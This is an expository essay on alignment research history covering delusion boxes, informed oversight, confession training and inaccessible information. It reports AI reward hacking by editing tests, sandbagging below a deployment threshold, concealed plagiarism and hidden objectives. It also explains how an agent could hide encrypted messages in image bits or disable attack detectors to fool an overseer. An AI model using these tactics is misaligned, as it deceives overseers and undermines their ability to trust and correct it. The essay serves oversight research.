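In state B, the system has put a printed picture in front of the camera, placed a rock of the right weight on the scale, and tricked the person into pressing the button. All current observations match those in state A, as they did with the screen in the vault. But φ has to support predictions about what would happen if the camera moved, and these differ between A and B, so φ plausibly puts B far from G and gives the fake a low utility. This improves on a goal defined on the current picture, and it doesn't require anyone to define a sandwich.

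In state C the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a delusion box, a device that Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The box is a virtual reality, programmed by the system itself, that responds to every action, including moving the camera, just as a room with a sandwich would. If φ keeps only what helps to predict observations, then φ(C) may equal φ(A), in which case C gets the same utility as a state with a real sandwich. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that putting a sandwich in a room is probably easier than programming a virtual world, but they thought the system would have a stronger incentive to use the box when the real task was very hard.

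Their tentative repair uses the moment before the system enters the box. At that point it can probably still back out and see that there is no sandwich, so φ should put this state far from A. Suppose the distance is 10. If φ(C) were within 1 of φ(A), φ would have to jump by at least 9 when the system entered the box. A rule that lets φ change by at most 2 per step would forbid this jump and keep φ(C) at least 8 away from φ(A). Researchers call features that obey such a rule slow features.

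The rule has two weaknesses. Putting a sandwich on a table is quick, and a φ that can't change quickly may fail to register it. A system might also enter the box in stages, closing off its ways out one at a time, and cover the distance of 10 in five permitted steps. Taylor and colleagues claimed only that the approach was worth exploring and needed more theoretical and experimental work.

### A version that someone could test

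Arbital's *Environmental goals* proposes a toy experiment on the same difficulty, with an apricot on a plate in place of the sandwich. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is 1 when the apricot is there. The agent receives a reward R and a complicated percept, which stands in for a video feed. In the first phase, the experimenters restrict the agent's actions, for instance by clipping every number it outputs to between 0 and 0.5, so that only some of the variables can change and R always equals E₁. When they lift the restriction, other variables begin to change, and some of their values produce the reward without an apricot, more easily than an apricot would.

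An agent trained by ordinary methods would probably learn to supply apricots in the first phase and switch to the cheaper fakes later. A successful agent would instead use its wider range of actions to get apricots onto plates more effectively. The proposal rules out the shortcut of stopping the agent from learning. It also rules out giving the agent a sensor it can never interfere with, because a capable agent in the real world could put a screen in front of any camera.

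One approach is to identify E₁ as the hidden cause of the reward while the agent is still too restricted to interfere. The other is to train the agent not to tamper. The experimenters loosen its restrictions several times and send an extra signal whenever it gets the reward by tampering. They then switch this signal off, loosen the restrictions further, and check whether the agent has learned to avoid tampering in general.

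In a signed remark on Arbital, Yudkowsky judged the tampering approach much closer to something researchers could try with the software of the time. He worried that it might teach the agent to avoid only the interference it causes itself. If someone else began to meddle with the reward button, he would have more confidence in an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal. He still wanted someone to try the tampering approach, since no one had.

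### Whether the problem comes from the example

In comments on the Arbital article, Christiano objected that the story about physics was misleading because it supposes that programmers point to carbon atoms, or to themselves, in a fixed ontology. The proposals he took seriously defined a system's behaviour in terms of its perceptions and let it learn what words refer to. Such a system could relearn what a programmer is under a new theory of physics, using the same method by which it first learned. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust along with its other beliefs.

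Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still considered this a serious concern, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had arrived at it independently. He now described the problem as "an artifact of the toy example", because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. He thought everyone agreed that this was a dead end for real goals, and he considered it almost as clearly a dead end for diamonds. He said people at MIRI gave a subtler justification when pressed, but he knew of no public text that explained it. He did accept that there was some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world.

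Christiano was right that AIXI-atomic fails because its designers fixed its ontology by hand. The sandwich example is harder to dismiss this way, because nobody hand-codes a sandwich and the system learns its own world model, yet its goal still doesn't distinguish the room from the box. Christiano's suggestion that a system could relearn what a programmer is assumes that it learned this correctly the first time. A system that had learned to recognise the appearance of a programmer would keep that mistake each time it adopted a new theory of physics.

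The argument continued when Jessica Taylor, the first author of the 2016 agenda, tried to work out how an AI could learn a person's values from behaviour. In one of her designs, the AI infers a utility function in the person's ontology and then translates it into its own, as de Blanc had proposed. Christiano asked instead for a credible way to infer what someone wants, even with complete information about what they would do in every situation. He couldn't see how anyone would solve this problem without dealing with ontology identification along the way, or how solving ontology identification would help.

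He thought they disagreed about method. In his view, MIRI's researchers thought ontology identification was a sensible place to start because any solution would have to deal with it. He thought a solution to a special case didn't matter much, since any full solution would deal with the problem. Taylor replied that even an easy version could be useful for systems with concrete physical tasks, and that she saw no promising way to attack the larger problem directly. She wanted at least one working model that kept its concept of diamond while it learned new physics. After some discussion, though, she shifted towards looking for approaches that avoid translating between ontologies.

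The approaches of this kind that Christiano knew of relied on human behaviour, for instance by having the AI imitate a person or choose plans that would look good in the person's ontology. Such a system needs no definition of diamond, because it relies on the person's judgement instead. But Christiano pointed out that these approaches work well only if the person can model the world as well as the AI can.

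## Judging an agent whose reasons the overseer cannot see

A system that relies on a person's judgement inherits that person's mistakes. Christiano described this difficulty in March 2016, in the post that introduced informed oversight. An agent A receives an input x and produces an output y. An overseer B examines both and returns a reward B(x, y), and training looks for a version of A that earns high rewards. B wants the true value, U(x, y), to be high, but U can depend on facts that B doesn't have. The problem is to change this procedure so that the trained agent maximises U as well as it can.

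The last few words mean that A's lack of ability doesn't count as a failure of oversight. For example, A might write a dull novel because it can't write a better one. Oversight does fail if A could have written that dull novel but copied a good one instead because B wouldn't notice.

According to Arbital, the basic procedure already works if B's reward is an efficient estimate of U relative to A, meaning that A can't predict any way in which the reward is wrong. If A's expectation of U(x, y) equals B(x, y) for every possible y, the output with the highest reward is also the one that A expects to be most valuable. B can still make many mistakes, as long as A can't predict them. For example, A can't exploit the errors of an overseer who misjudges a third of all novels at random. An overseer who is wrong only about books copied from forgotten authors may do more damage, if A has read those authors.

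Christiano's proposals at the time would have trained agents on a person's approval of their actions. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that this depends on a smarter agent, given time to think, being able to oversee a simpler one. Being smarter doesn't help if the overseer lacks a fact that the simpler agent used to choose its action.

### Copied novels and hidden messages

A system that plagiarises may be less intelligent than its reader by most measures. Taylor and colleagues added that it could use a simple scheme to rewrite the novel it copies, so that a text search finds nothing, although a person comparing the two books would see the copying at once.

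In a second example, system A produces pictures of cats. Each pixel's brightness is a number, and changing its last binary digit makes no visible difference. In an ordinary picture from A those digits would be random, but A could instead use them to send a message to a third party, C. A would encrypt the message with C's public key, which anyone can use, so that only C could decrypt it with the matching private key. The encrypted message also looks random, so an overseer without the private key has no effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart, however intelligent it is. It has to give them the same score, which means it either rewards hidden messages or fails to reward clean pictures.

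In other cases, the agent can prove that its work is good. In Arbital's Sudoku example, A solves a puzzle that has many solutions and outputs only part of its grid. B can solve the puzzle too, but its solutions mostly disagree with A's, so it can't tell whether the part belongs to a complete solution. A can prove that it does by showing the rest of the grid, and B can easily reward it for doing so. A has no similar way to prove that a cat picture is clean. A short proof exists only when something is wrong, and the agent that did it has the proof. A comment on Arbital's page therefore restates the problem as how to elicit the arguments that something is wrong.

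For the pictures, B might require A to generate its random digits using a procedure B can check. Arbital describes this idea as unlikely to generalise to other kinds of offence.

### Counting queries to an oracle

Christiano also reduced the problem to a toy model that ignores how much thinking A and B do and counts only their queries to an oracle, a huge table of random entries that they can consult one entry at a time. Here is one way to fill in the model with numbers.

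The task x is a string of 10 bits. A has to find a long string y whose entry in the oracle begins with x. B can check this with a single query. Each randomly chosen y passes with probability 1/2¹⁰, so an honest search takes about 1,024 queries on average.

The oracle also has a section of ready-made answers. If A looks up x together with any 80-bit key z, the oracle returns a y that passes B's check, so A needs only one query to cheat. B doesn't want these answers, for the same reason that it doesn't want copied novels, and U is therefore low for them.

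Given only y, B could look for the cheat by trying all 2⁸⁰ keys, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. At a billion queries a second, this would take 38 million years. An overseer that can make a million times as many queries as an honest A has roughly one chance in 10¹⁵ of finding the key. If A revealed z, which is only 80 bits long, B could confirm the cheat with one query, but A has no reason to reveal it.

### Whether reinforcement learning can avoid the problem

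Christiano argued that any approach to alignment that relies on reinforcement learning has to solve this problem. The reward comes from some process, such as a person, a program or an instrument, and training strengthens whatever that process rates highly. If A can find an output that it can tell is bad but that the process will rate as good, training pushes A towards that output, and a more capable A will find more such outputs. To prevent this, the process has to take account of what A knows.

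Training does produce such outputs when they are easy to reach. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to Qwen3-8B, a small language model, and in many cases let it edit the test file as well as its own program. The model could then pass by deleting a failing test instead of fixing the program. Without a penalty for cheating, 82–91% of passing solutions involved cheating. They then trained small classifiers to recognise cheating from the model's activations as it wrote code, and used the classifiers' scores to lower the reward. That share fell to 1–5%, and the model still produced honest, correct solutions.

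This fits Christiano's argument, because the reward improved once it used what the agent had computed. But the classifiers needed labeled examples. Most of the labels came from another language model, which could compare the tests before and after and see the results of 12 further tests hidden from the agent. Labeling was possible because someone could recognise these cheats once they had happened, whereas nobody could supply the labels in the oracle model.

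Jiang and colleagues also had to decide whether the labels should cover all attempts to cheat or only successful ones. In problems with editable tests, they trained classifiers both ways and measured how often each gave an attempted cheat a higher score than honest work on the same problem, where guessing would give 0.5. The rate was between 0.133 and 0.650 for classifiers trained only on successful attempts, and between 0.962 and 0.998 for those trained on all attempts. An overseer with access to the right information can still fail to recognize attempted cheating if its training labels cover only the successes.

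Christiano's argument also assumes that the agent knows something the overseer doesn't. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, gives mixed evidence on this. Its two judges agreed that agents had taken a shortcut improperly in 681 runs. In 404 of these (59.3%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own prose or questioned whether the method was valid, including 291 (42.7% of the 681) in which it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy. An overseer who read the prose carefully would have had the relevant fact in all 404 runs. In the other 277, the agent may not have known it was cheating, or it may have known and not said so.

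Waiting to see the consequences before setting the reward could avoid the problem for a novel, since a reader may eventually recognise the original. It doesn't help with the vault if no one ever looks behind the screen.

The argument is weaker as a prediction about any particular system. A model that starts training with a firm habit of writing original stories may never try copying one, and then the reward has no copying to strengthen. But its good behaviour would depend on that habit, and the reward would do nothing to preserve that habit if the model ever discovered copying.

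### Asking the agent to explain itself

Christiano's most direct attempted solution restricts A to models that B can read. B could then follow A's reasoning and see where the novel came from. Arbital objects that B would have to understand A's architecture, and that a solution with weaker assumptions would be preferable. The restriction could also be a serious drawback if it ruled out neural networks.

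Another option is to leave A unchanged and train a second model to extract explanations from A's computation. Researchers later tried this idea on the activations of language models. Someone has to reward the second model for good explanations, but an overseer who doesn't know about the copying will think an explanation that omits it is complete, so the original problem recurs when the overseer judges the explanations.

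A third proposal has A produce an explanation along with its output and rewards it for both. Let Info measure how much the explanation adds to B's understanding of the output, and let λ be the weight that the designers give it. A then maximises B + λ·Info. Suppose A has three options, with these illustrative scores:

| Output | B | Info | B + λ·Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
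| Concealed plagiarism | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Disclosed plagiarism | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 + λ |

Concealed plagiarism wins if λ is below 0.7. Above 0.7, disclosed plagiarism wins, and A will copy books to have something to disclose. Original work doesn't win at any λ, since 0.8 is less than 0.9. Giving the honest author some Info for stating that it copied nothing wouldn't help, because an agent that conceals its plagiarism can make the same statement.

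The result depends on concealed plagiarism scoring higher than original work. If it scored 0.75, original work would be the agent's best option for any λ below 0.6. But if cheating scores lower than honest work, the agent has no reason to cheat and the overseer hardly needs the explanation.

Christiano's remaining suggestion was to train the action and the explanation on separate objectives, so that only the explanation earns Info. A then no longer gains by copying books just to disclose the copying. If B reads the explanation before scoring the action, and the explanation is always complete, A can't conceal plagiarism, and original work wins with 0.8 against 0.2 for disclosed plagiarism. But the action's objective now rewards anything that keeps the explanation incomplete, such as copying in a way that is hard to describe. If B scores the action without the explanation, that objective no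 longer rewards making the action hard to explain. Copying still earns 0.9, however, so training continues to encourage it even though the overseer hears about it.

In MIRI's 2016 agenda, Taylor and colleagues took up Christiano's idea by proposing that the agent supply a report. For a story, they suggested a list of the works it refers to or copies. They wanted the report to be as informative as possible, even if that meant the story lost its high score. They could not say what form reports should take in general. A list of works can expose plagiarism but not hidden messages, and a format covering both would miss other problems its designers hadn't considered.

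### An overseer with a memory

Two of William Saunders's proposals try to repair the incentives in the table. *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, which he posted on LessWrong as William_S in May 2017, lets the overseer learn from past explanations. B uses all the earlier explanations to score each output before reading the output's own explanation, and rewards Info only for what is new in it.

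If λ = 1, the first time A copies a novel with its rewriting scheme and explains the trick, it earns 0.9 for the novel and 1 for the explanation. The next time, B recognises the scheme and gives the novel 0.2, and the explanation earns nothing because B has heard it before. Original work now earns more, at 0.8. Each output is a separate episode, so A can't gain by saving a trick for later.

This requires explanations that expose a whole class of tricks, but in the oracle model each disclosed key exposes only one ready-made answer, and B can't use it to identify other answers from the same section. Saunders acknowledged that deceptions of this sort would defeat the method. He also expected training to be difficult, because an agent is rewarded only once for each kind of explanation. An agent may also learn to carry out a deception well before it learns to explain it, and in the meantime nobody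 could tell that anything was wrong.

### Severe penalties for rare detections

Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, started from a principle of Jeremy Bentham's, that a punishment should be larger when it is less certain. Suppose a forbidden output earns a reward g, and B catches it with a small probability p. If B imposes a penalty of k/p whenever it catches one, the expected reward is about

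g − p · (k/p) = g − k,

which is negative for any k greater than g, no matter how small p is.

In a simplified version of his plagiarism case, the library has a million books and B compares each novel with one book chosen at random. B has a one in a million chance of catching a novel copied from a single book. With k = 1 the penalty is a million, so concealed plagiarism earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on average. Original work earns 0.8, so it is now the better choice.

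Saunders assumed that the agent would correctly model this reward scheme, which is a demanding assumption for a system that learns from the rewards it actually receives. If the agent copies 10,000 novels during training, it has about a 1% chance of ever being penalised, so it will most likely finish training having only been rewarded for copying. In the oracle model, p is 2⁻⁸⁰ if B tries one key per answer, so the penalty would have to exceed 10²⁴ and no realistic training run would include a single penalty.

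The penalties can also deter an agent from legitimate work. An agent that can't read the whole library risks writing an essay that happens to resemble a book it has never seen. Saunders's example is a choice between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. Accidental resemblance is much more likely with Shakespeare because so many people have written about him, so the agent picks the blog post even if the Shakespeare essay would be more valuable. The agent would also prefer actions whose faults, if they have any, are hard to find. Saunders's fix makes the expected penalty depend only on the probability that the action is forbidden. B would need to know p, or at least a lower bound on it, and Saunders admitted that p is hard to work out.

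He suggested that B might look for problems in places other than books, such as random locations in a record of A's memory. B could also treat random strings of text as advice about how A might be deceiving it. Nearly all of them would be nonsense, but he noted that a few might convince B that every safe action is forbidden.

Saunders's *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight* describes a version of the problem that researchers could run. An agent must alter data so that nobody can infer a sensitive fact from it, such as a person's sex. The overseer tests the altered data by trying to predict the fact, and the agent gets more reward if the overseer fails. The experimenters also reward the agent for hiding the same fact in the data in a form that its own network can decode. That network would serve as an explanation, since an overseer with a copy could see exactly what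 the data still reveal. The agent can choose how much noise to add to the copy, which determines how honest it is. Saunders expected the agent to find an encoding that it could read and the overseer couldn't, but the post reports no results.

### Training models to confess

*How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025), from the AI company OpenAI, describes a method that gives a model one reward for its answer and a separate one for its account of that answer. It doesn't mention Christiano's post or the 2016 agenda, so the method's similarity to that earlier work is not evidence that one led to the other.

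After a model answers, OpenAI sends it a message asking for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the answer, so if a model cheated on a test and admits it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for honesty.

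This matches the case in the table where B scores the action without the explanation, so we would expect cheating to continue and the overseer to find out. OpenAI claims no more than this, saying that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it. Developers could use confessions to repair a faulty test. If they used them to lower the reward for the answer, the agent would again have an incentive to keep its confessions incomplete.

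OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on evaluations designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of violations that went unconfessed would be higher. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the failures to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

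One experiment used the same weak judge to reward both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. During training, the judge got worse at detecting these failures, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

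*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this result by comparing the chances of success. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task passes 10% of the time, while an attempt to fool the grader works 50% of the time. The model will learn to cheat. If the judge of the confession is just as easy to fool, a false denial also passes half the time. But the model can support a true admission by showing how it cheated, so the judge has only one specific claim to check. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, confessing gets the model more reward on average than denying.

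The explanation is convincing for miscounted words but fails in the oracle model. There, an agent that took a ready-made answer and denies it looks exactly like an honest agent, so the judge has to accept the denial nearly every time. A true admission that includes the key would also pass, but it would earn no more than the lie. The designers could give extra reward for admissions that the judge can verify. Under a combined reward, this would make the agent cheat in order to confess, as it did for λ above 0.7. Under separate rewards it shouldn't, because the extra reward doesn't apply to the answer. This seems to be an advantage of separating the rewards. The extra reward still requires a judge who can understand the admission, and a model that makes at least one such admission during training, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

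Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became more likely to state that the behaviour had violated a particular instruction. Confessions got worse on one evaluation, in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, giving it a motive to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

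Taylor and colleagues' doubt about the form of reports applies here too. The model writes its own list of instructions, which is more flexible than a list of copied books. But Barak and colleagues caution that a rigid format may miss problems nobody thought to ask about, which a model's written reasoning can sometimes reveal.

### Honesty by example

A model can also learn to report on itself from examples, without a reward for honesty. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) wrote 385 school-level questions and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. The model gave the right answer in one and a wrong answer in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

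The test was much harder. The model worked on long tasks, such as booking flights. Its instructions also gave it a hidden objective, such as using only one expensive airline, and told it to keep this secret. The researchers then asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the replies by F1, which is 1 if the model admits to every hidden objective and never admits to one it doesn't have. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having one and scored 0, while the trained model scored 0.98. Over four further questions, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

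Li and colleagues found no significant change in how often the model completed its hidden objective or how often it did so undetected. As with confessions, the overseer learns more without the model's behaviour changing. The hidden objective was also a sentence in the model's instructions, which the model could simply repeat. It reported the objective whether or not it had achieved it. To report that a diamond is missing from the vault, the model would have to describe something that nobody had written down for it.

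Both methods train the same weights that produce the model's ordinary answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) notes that honesty training could in theory make those answers worse, and keeps its honest reporter in a small set of additional weights that are switched off while the main model works, so training the reporter can't change the main model's behaviour. Barak and colleagues see a benefit in shared weights, because a confessing model can draw on everything it computed while answering, including what it never wrote down. They had not yet measured how much this improves confessions.

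### What the judge would believe

The most serious objection to confessions came from a reader in the forum discussion of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues. The reader described a model that does something wrong which a human would find hard to notice. When asked to confess, the model writes what a human would have said after looking at the evidence that is easy to check. It might do this to deceive, or because its earlier training taught it to answer that way. Verifying its statement that everything is fine is then as hard as verifying the original answer. Another reader said the approach was mostly a rediscovery of where work on eliciting latent knowledge had started four years earlier.

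The first reader did expect confessions to help as long as models are bad at predicting which false statements will go unnoticed. A model that can't predict what its judge will notice risks being caught whenever it lies, so telling the truth may be safer. A third participant suggested varying the scenarios to keep models from ever predicting exactly how a human will evaluate them.

In the same discussion, someone argued that training a language model mostly strengthens tendencies it already has, so a few wrongly rewarded lies might do little harm to a model already inclined to be honest. The reply was that random errors and consistent ones have different effects. If a judge occasionally mistakes a lie for the truth at random, the errors may average out. But a model that writes whatever the judge would believe is rewarded whenever an honest model would be, and also when the judge would mistake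 the truth for a lie.

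## Knowing everything the agent knows: 2018 to 2021

A model that writes whatever its judge would believe needs to know something the judge doesn't. By early 2019 Christiano had written a second post on informed oversight, in which he required more of the overseer than he had in 2016. He now wanted the overseer to be able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is.

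Christiano's new example was an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits may let an intruder in. In the plagiarism example, the overseer lacked a book that the agent had read, but here they can see everything the agent sees without understanding everything it understands. Christiano argued that an overseer can miss an attack just as easily by failing to understand what they observe as by failing to observe it.

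If the owner gives a high reward whenever it looks as if no attack took place, the agent can earn it by disabling whatever would have revealed an attack. An agent told to acquire resources could convince its owner that they have resources they don't.

The agent gets its extra understanding from training. Gradient descent strengthens whatever reasoning helps the agent act well, including reasoning that no person wrote down or noticed. An overseer can study the same data, but Christiano saw no guarantee that the overseer's explicit methods would find everything the agent had learned.

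### Rejecting what the overseer can't follow

In the comments, Wei Dai asked why this was a problem, since an overseer who can't see why an action is good could give it a low score.

Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. Suppose a network setting reduces break-ins and nobody can say why. An overseer who rejects it gives up that benefit, and a developer with a less careful overseer will have a better product. Christiano wanted safe systems to be competitive, meaning about as useful as the unsafe ones people could build instead. A more capable overseer might eventually understand the setting, but by then the agent would be capable of subtler actions that the overseer still couldn't explain.

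Dai suggested that the overseer could look at the record and see that the setting works. But in Christiano's view, an overseer who accepts a good record as sufficient still has the original problem, since the agent may know the record is misleading. He also doubted that anyone could sort actions into those they understand and those they don't. Every action has many consequences, and the overseer can't rule out the ones they haven't thought of.

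Christiano thought that judging each action as if it had been the overseer's own idea would miss a difference. People who work out a sophisticated plan themselves usually know why it works, but an overseer may not know why the agent's plan works. The exceptions are plans that people find by luck or with a very powerful search, and he considered powerful searches dangerous for the same reason that he considered the agent dangerous.

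Dai gave a good counterexample in which nobody has an agent that knows more than they do. Someone with an imperfect detector tries several ways to protect a network, and one of them happens to keep the detector from noticing attacks. The alarms stop, so the person does more of the same. Christiano had already accepted that the risk can appear whenever an overseer relies on what worked in the past, even if they never wait to see the results of the current action. The example suggests that the root problem is selecting actions by a faulty signal. An agent makes this worse because it can search through far more options and may represent the fault and aim for it.

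Dai also asked why the agent couldn't explain its actions. Christiano replied that the overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, and the agent proposing the action has no incentive to tell the overseer. A second AI system could be rewarded for finding faults, a method called debate, but it was an open question whether debate would work. Christiano's other reason was that the agent's knowledge may rest on complicated patterns across its training data, which a brief explanation can't convey.

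Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Dai had assumed, from Christiano's older proposals, that overseers would reward only actions whose good consequences they could foresee. Christiano sometimes explained why that rule makes a system uncompetitive, and at other times why dropping it makes the system unsafe. Before the misunderstanding was discovered, Dai had complained that informed oversight was less clearly defined than some of the other problems Christiano was working on.

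The new demand requires the overseer to know the facts the model knows, but not to understand everything the model does. Christiano's example was linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. A computer finds the best line much faster than a person working by hand, but he thought the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that the person lacks.

### A definition of being better informed

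Christiano worked at OpenAI in this period and, according to Filan (2021), eventually ran its language model alignment team. He hoped to give overseers more knowledge through amplification, in which a person answers hard questions by splitting them among AI assistants. The person and assistants together then train the next assistant. In the idealised version, called HCH, the person consults copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. Both versions depend on such a team being able to know everything that the system it oversees knows.

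*Towards formalizing universality*, which Christiano had published by mid-January 2019, tries to define this condition. It compares the team's estimate of a quantity X, written 𝔼¹[X], with the estimate that one can attribute to the agent, written 𝔼²[X]. Requiring the team to be closer to the truth than the agent on every question would be too strict, because learning a true fact can make some estimates worse. Someone who learns that the vault's alarm stayed silent will become more confident that the diamond is safe, even if a thief cut the wire.

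Christiano therefore brought in a third set of beliefs, 𝔼, which belongs to whoever is deciding whether to trust the team. The team's beliefs dominate the agent's if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, someone who learns what both the team and the agent believe should still go by the team's estimate.

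In the vault example, let X be 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if it isn't. After looking at tomorrow's predicted picture, the team estimates X at 0.95. The agent's internals represent a screen in front of the camera, which justifies an estimate of 0.02. Let Φ be the fact that the estimates are 0.95 and 0.02. The right side of the equation is 0.95. If the person deciding knows that the agent has a good record of modeling such rooms, the left side will be close to 0.02, so the team doesn't dominate. If the team had found the screen in the agent's computation and lowered its own estimate to 0.02, the two sides would match on this question.

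The team epistemically dominates a computation if it passes this test against every set of beliefs that one could reasonably attribute to the computation. No fixed team could pass for every computation, because some computations are far more sophisticated than the team. Christiano therefore allowed the team to grow with the computation it oversees, ideally staying only slightly more powerful, and to use that computation as a hint. A family of teams is universal if, for every computation, it includes a team that epistemically dominates that computation. Geoffrey Irving, also at OpenAI, called a similar property belief closure.

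The definition depends heavily on whose beliefs 𝔼 represents. One commenter pointed out that if the person deciding has just thought of a random number, no team can match their knowledge of it. A debate that Alice judges may therefore fail the test for Bob, unless he thinks Alice knows everything he knows. Christiano agreed that the team would have to know every fact the person deciding knows, and hoped that a better definition would remove this dependence.

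Even a universal team could be fooled, because an agent might act on an assumption that the team considers silly and turn out to be right by luck. But if the team is universal, the developers have no reason to expect the agent's tricks to succeed. Christiano thought this was enough, because the case for worrying about such an agent depends on having a reason to expect trouble.

### What a computation believes

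Applying the test requires a value for 𝔼²[X], but a neural network doesn't come with a list of its beliefs. Christiano's solution for the team was to ask it questions and treat its answers as its beliefs. Doing the same with the agent would be circular, because the worry is that it won't tell people what it knows.

Christiano considered several ways to attribute beliefs to a computation. One is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it must believe about the position. Another is to ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had been composite, it seems to know that 113,327 is prime. But 113,327 is prime in every possible world, and Christiano wasn't sure anyone could define precisely what the program "would have" done if it were composite.

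He required the team to dominate the beliefs that every reasonable method produces, rather than choosing one method. A chess program has beliefs about winning if someone describes it as trying to win, and beliefs about people if they describe it as trying to look human. Silly attributions do no harm, because someone who interprets a program's output as an opinion about God's wishes has no reason to trust that opinion over the team's. A computation is hard to dominate only when it does work that makes its beliefs accurate.

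The word "reasonable" is hard to define here. Christiano's intuition was that the method of attribution shouldn't work out the answer itself. Suppose a method reads a network's activations, runs its own enormous physics simulation, and reports where the diamond is. The simulation found the diamond, so it would be wrong to say that the network knew where it was. Yet any method that reads beliefs out of unfamiliar numbers has to do some computation, and Christiano had no rule for how much is too much. He relied on examples and called this the most informal step in the post.

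A commenter objected that nobody can, in general, deduce a system's beliefs from its outputs, because different combinations of beliefs and irrationality produce the same behaviour. Another asked whether a program that converts images between formats has a belief about which format is better. Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes, and that the only question was which methods of attributing beliefs are reasonable. That position may protect the definition, but an overseer still has to find the accurate beliefs among the others before using them.

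### A room made of atoms

One of Christiano's cases shows how close this comes to ontology identification. A computation answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it. Alice and Bob are in the room, and the computation's forecasts have been accurate, so a reasonable method might attribute extensive beliefs about them to the computation. But an overseer who can read the simulation sees only a list of atoms and their positions.

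To compete, the overseer has to look for what Christiano called a bridging hypothesis, a statement of how the atoms relate to people and their actions. The more a hypothesis explains, the stronger the evidence for it. If grouping certain atoms as "Alice" explains facts the overseer already knows about her, the overseer has some reason to believe the grouping and use it to infer facts they don't know. Christiano hoped this search would not be much harder than finding the simulation.

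In a stranger case, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule, and outputs only one cell, the probability that the market will rise. The other cells may hold good estimates about the rest of the economy, but nobody has labeled the rows. The overseer can check the forecasts but has to guess which row stands for which fact. Christiano hoped that the right guess would also be the simplest explanation, because it would account for both why the rule is consistent with known relations between the facts and why the forecasts succeed.

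Christiano described this discussion as speculative, and no formal theory of probability covered the inferences he had in mind. He also thought none of the practical versions of amplification or debate he listed would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms. The bridging hypothesis serves the same purpose as the search for carbon atoms in a learned world model, although *Towards formalizing universality* doesn't mention ontology identification. By January 2019, the overseer's problem was already partly one of translation, and Christiano seems to have arrived at this view by thinking about oversight.

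### Information that nobody can check

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) then named the information that an overseer can't train a model to provide. Its example was a model that predicts very well what Alice will say next. The model's developers can compare each prediction with what she says. The model may represent her thoughts in detail to make these predictions, but if the developers ask it what she is thinking, they can't check the answer.

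Information is accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on other accessible information would provide it correctly. For example, a model trained to predict what happens within a day might also predict correctly a month ahead. All other information is inaccessible. Whether information is accessible therefore depends on how models generalise as well as on what people can check, so better training methods could make more of it accessible.

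Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* repeats several of Christiano's pairs of accessible and inaccessible information. People can check what is on their financial statement but not so easily how much money they really have, and whether they are coughing but not what their immune system is doing. An agent trained on the accessible half of a pair can do well in training by changing the statement while leaving the bank account empty.

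Christiano also worried that helpful agents could be outcompeted. *Notes on Learning the Prior* recounts his argument that developers can train helpful agents only towards goals that people can check. Other agents might use inaccessible information to pursue long-term goals of their own. If such agents became common, they could gain influence at the expense of the helpful ones, which can't use what they know in the same way on people's behalf.

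This argument requires both that models know important things they don't report and that agents have their own goals. The first condition alone creates the problem of getting that information out, and Christiano's proposals over the following year mostly focused on this problem.

### Borrowing a person's prior

One way to make information accessible is to change how a model generalises. Any learning method has a prior, which is its preference for some hypotheses over others before it sees the data. According to the Alignment Newsletter, a neural network's prior is significantly worse than a person's. Christiano proposed a method called learning the prior, which is meant to get a network's performance while relying on a human prior. Beth Barnes later explained the method under the name imitative generalisation.

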